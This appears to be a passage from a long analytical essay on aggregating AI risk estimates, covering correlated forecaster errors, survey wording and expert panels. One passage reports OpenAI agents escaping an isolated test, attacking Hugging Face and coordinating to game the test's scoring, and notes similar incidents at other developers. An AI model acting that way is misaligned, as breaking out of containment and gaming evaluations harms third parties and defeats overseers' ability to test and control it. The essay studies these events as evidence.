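Suppose n actors have the same variance, σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of k independent estimates would have variance σ²/k, so the n actors are worth

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this equivalence and found that the upper limits on precision are often remarkably low. The effective number of sources never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.5, two actors count as 1.33, four as 1.6 and ten as 1.82, and no number of actors counts as two.

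Four independent Cs are as informative as one B. But if the Cs' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand of them are less informative than one B, because they count as fewer than two independent Cs. No number of Cs can match one B unless the correlation is below 0.25.

Correlation has the opposite effect on actors who don't pool. If their errors are similar, one of them is less likely to be far too optimistic while the rest are right. The table shows how often a harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead when there are four actors, each as noisy as B.

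| Correlation | Effective number of sources | Each acts on its own estimate | All act on the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 28% | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make its best remedy, averaging the estimates, less effective. Correlation therefore only hurts a group that already shares its estimates. With twenty actors and a correlation of 0.5, the harmful step goes ahead about 65% of the time if each acts alone, down from 97% with independent errors. If they act on the average of their estimates, it goes ahead 8% of the time, up from almost never with independent errors.

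### A bias common to a group

If every member of a group has the same bias, their average has it too. Suppose AI developers are each as precise as A but share a hidden error with a standard deviation of 1, perhaps because they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems fail. One developer's estimate has a variance of 1.25, of which 1 comes from the shared error. Averaging in a second developer's estimate lowers the variance only to 1.125, and adding more developers can't bring it below 1.

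Pairing the first developer with C, an outsider that doesn't share the error, lowers the variance to 0.95. Adding C helps more than adding any number of developers, even though C's noise has sixteen times the variance of a developer's. Using B instead of C would lower the variance to 0.56. An outsider helps more than a second developer as long as the outsider's standard deviation is below about 3.4.

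Statisticians who combine medical trials often allow for hidden errors by using random-effects weights. They add the same between-source variance, τ², to each source's variance, so each weight is proportional to 1/(σ_i² + τ²). With τ² = 1, A, B and C get weights of 53%, 33% and 13%, the same as in the earlier example where each had its own hidden bias.

The group can estimate τ² from how far apart the estimates are. If A reports −1, B +1 and C +1.25, the precision-weighted average is −0.51. The actors' squared distances from that average, each multiplied by the actor's precision, add up to 4.0. If the stated precisions were right, the expected sum would be 2, one less than the number of actors. For these three precisions, each unit of τ² adds 2 to the expected sum, so a reasonable estimate of τ² is 1. The pooled estimate then rises to −0.03, almost a tie. Three reports give only a very rough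 estimate of τ², but such a large disagreement is a reason to rely less heavily on A.

Random-effects weights assume that each source's hidden error is separate. The right weights depend on who shares the error:

| Hidden error with standard deviation 1 | A | B | C | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 19% | 5% | 0.19 |
| A separate one for each actor | 53% | 33% | 13% | 0.67 |
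| One that A and B share, none for C | 62% | 15% | 23% | 0.92 |
| One that all three share | 76% | 19% | 5% | 1.19 |

When A and B share an error, C gets more weight than B, even though C is the noisiest of the three. When all three share an error, the weights are the same as if they shared none, because no choice of weights can reduce it. Similarly, a corollary in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* shows that if everyone has the same bias, the size of that bias does not affect the advantage of good weights over a simple average. An error shared by everyone is also the most dangerous kind, because it adds nothing to the disagreement between them.

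### When precision weights still beat a simple average

In *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, Klein and Sprenger also prove that unequal weights can be better than a simple average when errors are correlated. They assume that nobody is biased and that the weights meet either of the conditions that make them better when errors are independent. The weights remain better if no covariance is negative and, for any two members, the one with more weight has a covariance with each third member that is no larger than the other's.

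The paper describes this condition as experts being less correlated with the group than non-experts are. But covariance also depends on how noisy the members are, which makes the condition easier to meet. If every pair among A, B and C has a correlation of 0.5, the covariances are 0.25 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. The condition holds, and the pooled variance is 0.32 with precision weights and 0.97 with a simple average. A alone has a lower variance than either, at 0.25, so precision weights can beat a simple average without being the best choice.

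A second part of the theorem covers groups in which only some members have correlated errors. Precision weights still do better if those members satisfy the same condition among themselves and their average weight is no higher than the whole group's. The result therefore covers a group whose weaker members copy one another, but not one whose leading experts all overlook the same thing.

Suppose three insiders' estimates each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, while an independent outsider's estimate has a variance of 2. Because of the correlation, the three insiders together are only as informative as 1.07 independent insiders. Weighting each estimate by its precision ignores this, giving the outsider 14% of the weight and a pooled variance of 0.73. A simple average gives the outsider 25% and lowers the variance to 0.65. The best weight for the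 outsider is 32%.

### How correlated forecasters are

Different teams of experts can make very similar errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models from a shared forecasting project during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their combined forecast had 34% less error than a baseline, while the best single model had 33% less. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the improvement would have been 97%. Many models formed clusters in which the correlation between errors was often above 0.95.

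Individual human forecasters seem to be less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds. At that level, even a huge crowd would be equivalent to only about three to ten independent forecasters. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 among three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions about events. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

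That figure overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro measured errors against actual outcomes. If an event had a 70% chance and did not happen, every well-informed forecaster would err in the same direction. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, avoided the problem of chance outcomes by asking 15 openly available models for quantities with known values, which produced 2.5 million answers. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from different models count as 1.65 independent answers. Thirty from the same model count as only 1.1. Some of this correlation could come from flawed questions or answer keys, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference.

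Letting copies of a model debate did not change the error they shared. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the answers were not much more accurate. An actor that consults several AI analysts should therefore not treat their agreement after a discussion as independent confirmation.

Using better models may not reduce shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that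 it would have given too. A model that a company uses to check another model's safety analysis could overrate it for the same reason.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose an error that many models shared.

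*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that including a dissimilar forecaster improves a pool. It tested every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions about events. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its predictions differed most from the others'. Removing it from the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The sample was small and the paper gives no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

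Combining models that make different errors can make up for only so much inaccuracy. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed models of similar accuracy, the mixtures had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model in it.

It is less clear whether people who consult AI models adopt the models' errors. Spiro studied 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but movement towards the correct answers explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they may rely on AI models less than a company's ordinary analysts.

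## What is known about the precision and bias of real AI risk estimates

In the examples, the standard deviations of A, B and C were known. For real estimates of AI risk, we have to infer the noise from how widely people disagree and how much their answers change with the way the question is asked. Forecasts that have since resolved can also help, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

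### Who gives estimates, and of what

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, and that the mean was 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

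The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the median estimates for 2100 as 5% among experts and 2.4% among superforecasters, and for 2030 as 0.3% and 0.1%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster.

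| Who | Event | Deadline | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |
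| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 70% |

The researchers' 10% and the LEAP experts' 5% are estimates of different outcomes. People could lose control of their future without mass deaths, and humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of the population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a far lower threshold, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach that threshold by 2030. Pooling these figures would treat differences in definition as random error.

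Current and former employees of AI companies have given personal estimates with different deadlines and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures alongside his. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without a deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. News reports can also misstate deadlines. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's "next decade" in the body, but its summary says "this decade", which would end several years sooner.

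Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Pooling the models' answers with the researchers' 10% could therefore count the same opinions twice.

### How widely people disagree

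Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Those quartiles are 3.5 apart on the log-odds scale. The answers don't follow a bell curve even on this scale, because the lower quartile is 2.4 below the median and the upper one is only 1.1 above it. If the answers did follow one, a gap of 3.5 would mean a standard deviation of about 2.6, so a typical researcher would be noisier than C.

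Experts disagree less about technical progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when LEAP asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81% and a quarter gave at most 30%. By the same conversion, the standard deviation of their estimates was 1.7.

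Some of this spread is not noise, since two researchers may know different things or hold different theories of how an advanced system would behave. The bias, information and noise (BIN) model, published by Satopää and colleagues in 2021, formally separates the three components once outcomes are known. In the model, an event happens if a sum of causes, which has a variance of 1, is positive. Each forecaster has a signal about that sum. Information is the covariance between the signal and the sum, noise is the rest of the signal's variance, and bias is a constant shift in the signal. The forecaster turns the signal into a probability as though it had no noise or bias.

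If half of all events happen, someone who always says 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. A forecaster with information of 0.5, no noise and no bias has an error of 0.167. Adding noise of 0.5 raises the error to 0.232, which removes about four-fifths of the improvement over always saying 50%. Adding a bias of 0.5 instead raises it only to 0.210. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. They found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all helped partly by reducing noise.

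Fitting the model requires many events with known outcomes, including some that happened and some that did not. So we can use it to estimate how noisy people's forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are, but not how noisy their forecasts of extinction are.

LEAP's members also state how uncertain they are, which gives a clue to the reliability of their forecasts that doesn't depend on outcomes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each account for roughly half of the total variation. We would expect an even split if errors were independent, everyone judged their own noise correctly, and chance played no part in outcomes. But chance adds to each person's uncertainty without adding to the disagreement, and shared errors reduce the disagreement, so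 disagreement should make up less than half. The even split suggests that many experts are too sure of their forecasts, or that they start from different priors.

### How much the wording matters

In the 2024 survey, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and do so more cheaply, by 2042. When they were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain this 56-year gap. Different definitions may account for part of it.

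Wording affects the risk estimates too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. If answers were as spread out then as in 2024, that difference is equivalent to shifting everyone's log-odds by about 0.86, or multiplying the odds by 2.4. A shift of this size would move a median of 10% down to about 4.5% or up to about 21%.

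Adding respondents doesn't reduce this error, because everyone who gets the same wording shares it. If all 1,489 answers in the pooled 2024 sample had been independent, chance alone would typically move a median of 10% by less than one percentage point. The poll looks very precise by that measure, as the parcel readings did when the tray was left on the scales.

Members of the public are much more sensitive to how a question is phrased. In an extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the phrasing changed. No weighting scheme could make such an unstable estimate reliable.

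Critics have argued that such questions can create the concern they measure, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* does of the AI Impacts survey. When a separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict the 10% median, since people can take a risk seriously while worrying more about something else.

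Even professional forecasters can misreport what they asked. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its LEAP launch report after an outside writer examined how it had described one question. The question had asked panelists to predict a judgement that other people would make, not to give their own.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

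AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey to researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% responded. People who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. In the pooled sample, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes. If 30% of nonrespondents would have given that answer, the share among everyone invited would be 32%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that nearly everyone who was asked the extinction questions in the 2023 survey answered them. The count for each question was well below the total because the survey assigned most questions at random to part of the sample, though some critics supposed that only a few respondents had answered. The selection therefore does not seem to come from respondents skipping these questions.

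A self-selected audience can give a very different estimate from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap largely to who attended, but it lists other differences, including a change to the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

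The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it recruited from. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from academia, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. A sample with more company staff might well have forecast faster progress.

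Commercial interest could push estimates of danger up or down, and it is hard to tell which. AI company employees who have spoken publicly give figures at or above the median of surveyed researchers. Their warnings seem to go against their employers' interest, but talk of enormous danger can also make a product seem powerful. Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former company employees. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her.

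The sample is also a poor guide to company opinion. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade, a nonprofit, found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade says the sample is not representative. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not whether a company's official assessments lean towards reassurance.

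The 2022 tournament also had a selection problem. Of its domain experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long given AI risk a high priority. The meetups may have drawn people who already understood the risk, or they may have spread a shared error, and we cannot tell which from these percentages.

### Underestimating AI progress

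There is better evidence of bias in forecasts of progress. Unbiased forecasters should revise their forecasts in either direction about equally often, since they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. The AI Impacts date for machines that outperform humans at every task has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Three revisions by partly different groups are weak evidence by themselves, but there was a similar shift in LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

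Someone who expects slow progress will probably also underestimate the danger. LEAP asked experts for the risk of catastrophe by 2100 under two assumptions about the speed of progress up to 2030. The median was 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

These answers allow a rough estimate of how much the bias matters. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' overall 5% would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress. If the right chance is 60%, the risk rises to 6.8%, a shift of 0.33 in log-odds. Even if rapid progress were certain, the shift would be only 0.75, less than a third of the standard deviation among surveyed researchers. These figures are approximate because medians do not combine exactly in this way and progress could fall between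 the two scenarios. Most of the disagreement about danger must therefore come from something other than views about the speed of progress, such as how hard people think it will be to control a very capable system.

### Does a good record go with high or low estimates?

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that it asked separately about extinction and lesser catastrophes. The median probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The tournament rewarded participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

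The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. At the group level, then, accuracy was not associated with higher or lower estimates of risk.

Another result from the original tournament, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, links lower risk estimates to higher "intersubjective accuracy", which measures how well people predict one another's forecasts. This measure is a useful stand-in when nobody will know the answer for decades, but it doesn't show that the lower estimates are right, because someone can predict a crowd's forecasts very well even when the crowd is wrong.

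The two groups' equal accuracy on the 38 questions somewhat limits how different their weights should be. If the questions were independent and the errors followed a bell curve, equal accuracy would be consistent with a true ratio of the groups' variances between about one half and two. The real questions were less informative, because many had yes-or-no outcomes and one surprise could affect several of them. A forecaster who judged the next three years well may also have no special insight into 2100.

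In LEAP, superforecasters gave the smaller AI disaster a higher chance than experts did, 70% against 62%, but gave the catastrophe a lower one. This casts doubt on the idea that they are simply optimists, since a constant bias towards optimism would have lowered both estimates. In their written reasons, some forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective measures before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. If superforecasters rely on this belief more than experts do, that could explain why they were higher on the disaster but lower on the catastrophe. If the belief is wrong, every catastrophe estimate that depends on it will be biased, even if the same people forecast smaller events accurately.

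### What developers' ratings and later events reveal

Developers mostly express risk as a judgement about a particular model. Anthropic published company-wide risk reports in February and August 2026, along with system cards, which are safety documents for individual models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the August report as a redacted version, and outsiders can't fully check the precision of an assessment if part of the evidence is missing.

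Many of these judgements cannot be turned into log-odds. OpenAI says that Astra, the model it released in September 2026, is safer than its predecessors. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics notes that it may also be less transparent. If both are true, OpenAI's estimate of the danger is now lower but noisier. An actor with a pessimistic prior should then require a more favourable estimate before releasing a model, and might hold back one that looked safer than the last.

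In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening. At OpenAI's invitation, the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research investigated. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test was scored and game it.

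OpenAI implicitly judged its isolation good enough when it ran the test, and for this test it was wrong. But one failure can't show how noisy OpenAI's judgements are. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an escape at 1% per test and an outside evaluator puts it at 5%. Someone who hears only of two escapes will think the evidence favours the evaluator by 25 to one. If the two escapes happened in 100 independent tests, the full record favours the developer by 2.3 to one. To compare the two estimators, we also need to know about the tests without escapes, which news coverage leaves out.

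Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. If their errors had been independent noise, some companies would have trusted their safeguards too much and others would have been too cautious. Several failures of the same kind suggest a shared error, perhaps in how the companies build such tests. Here too the evidence is one-sided, because a company that was too cautious would have had no incident to disclose.

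A disagreement between a developer and a government can be even harder to interpret. On June 12, 2026, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. The company and the government may have judged the danger differently, or they may have agreed about the danger and valued foreign access differently. In the second case, the disagreement provides no information about the precision of either side's estimate.

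The suspension also shows that whether a forecast comes true can depend on a small detail of the question. The median LEAP expert had just given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The directive did not count because it came after the release.

### Weighting two real groups

The LEAP medians of 2.4% and 5% can be pooled directly because they describe the same event and deadline. The table shows the average of their log-odds with equal weights and with weights of 80% and 20%, which would be right if one group were four times as precise as the other. It also shows both averages for the medians from the 2022 tournament, which are now mainly of historical interest. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which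 describes a project that brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Estimates | Equal weights | 80% on the lower estimate | 80% on the higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP 2026: 2.4% and 5% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Tournament 2022: 2.1% and 12% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Adversarial collaboration: 0.12% and 20% | 1.7% | 0.35% | 7.9% |

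The pooled estimate for the LEAP groups depends little on which group is more precise. If the groups' equal records in the tournament also apply here, so that neither group's variance is more than twice the other's, the pooled estimate lies between 3.1% and 3.9%. The gap between experts and superforecasters was much wider in 2022, mostly because the experts' median was higher then. The two projects had different participants, so the lower median doesn't prove that experts have become less worried.

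In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the choice of weights changes the answer more than twentyfold. The gap between the two sides should not be treated as ordinary noise, because the organisers chose people at the extremes and neither side moved much after working through the question together. If the two sides hold rival theories of what advanced AI will do, averaging their probabilities directly is better. Equal weights then give 10%, and weights of 80% and 20% give 4% or 16%, depending on which side gets the larger weight.

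Errors that the groups share may matter more than how the groups are weighted. Suppose the equally weighted LEAP estimate of 3.5% still has an uncertainty of 0.86 in log-odds, the size of the shift caused by question wording in the AI Impacts survey. Averaging the probability over that uncertainty raises the estimate to 4.7%, which is higher than the estimate when experts get 80% of the weight.

These numbers cover everything that people might do with AI by 2100, including steps that other actors will take anyway, so none of them is the risk of releasing one system. An actor deciding on a step needs to know how much risk that step adds. The difference between LEAP's scenarios is closer to this. Experts put the risk at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, but no single company controls that whole difference, and the panel did not estimate any one company's share of it.
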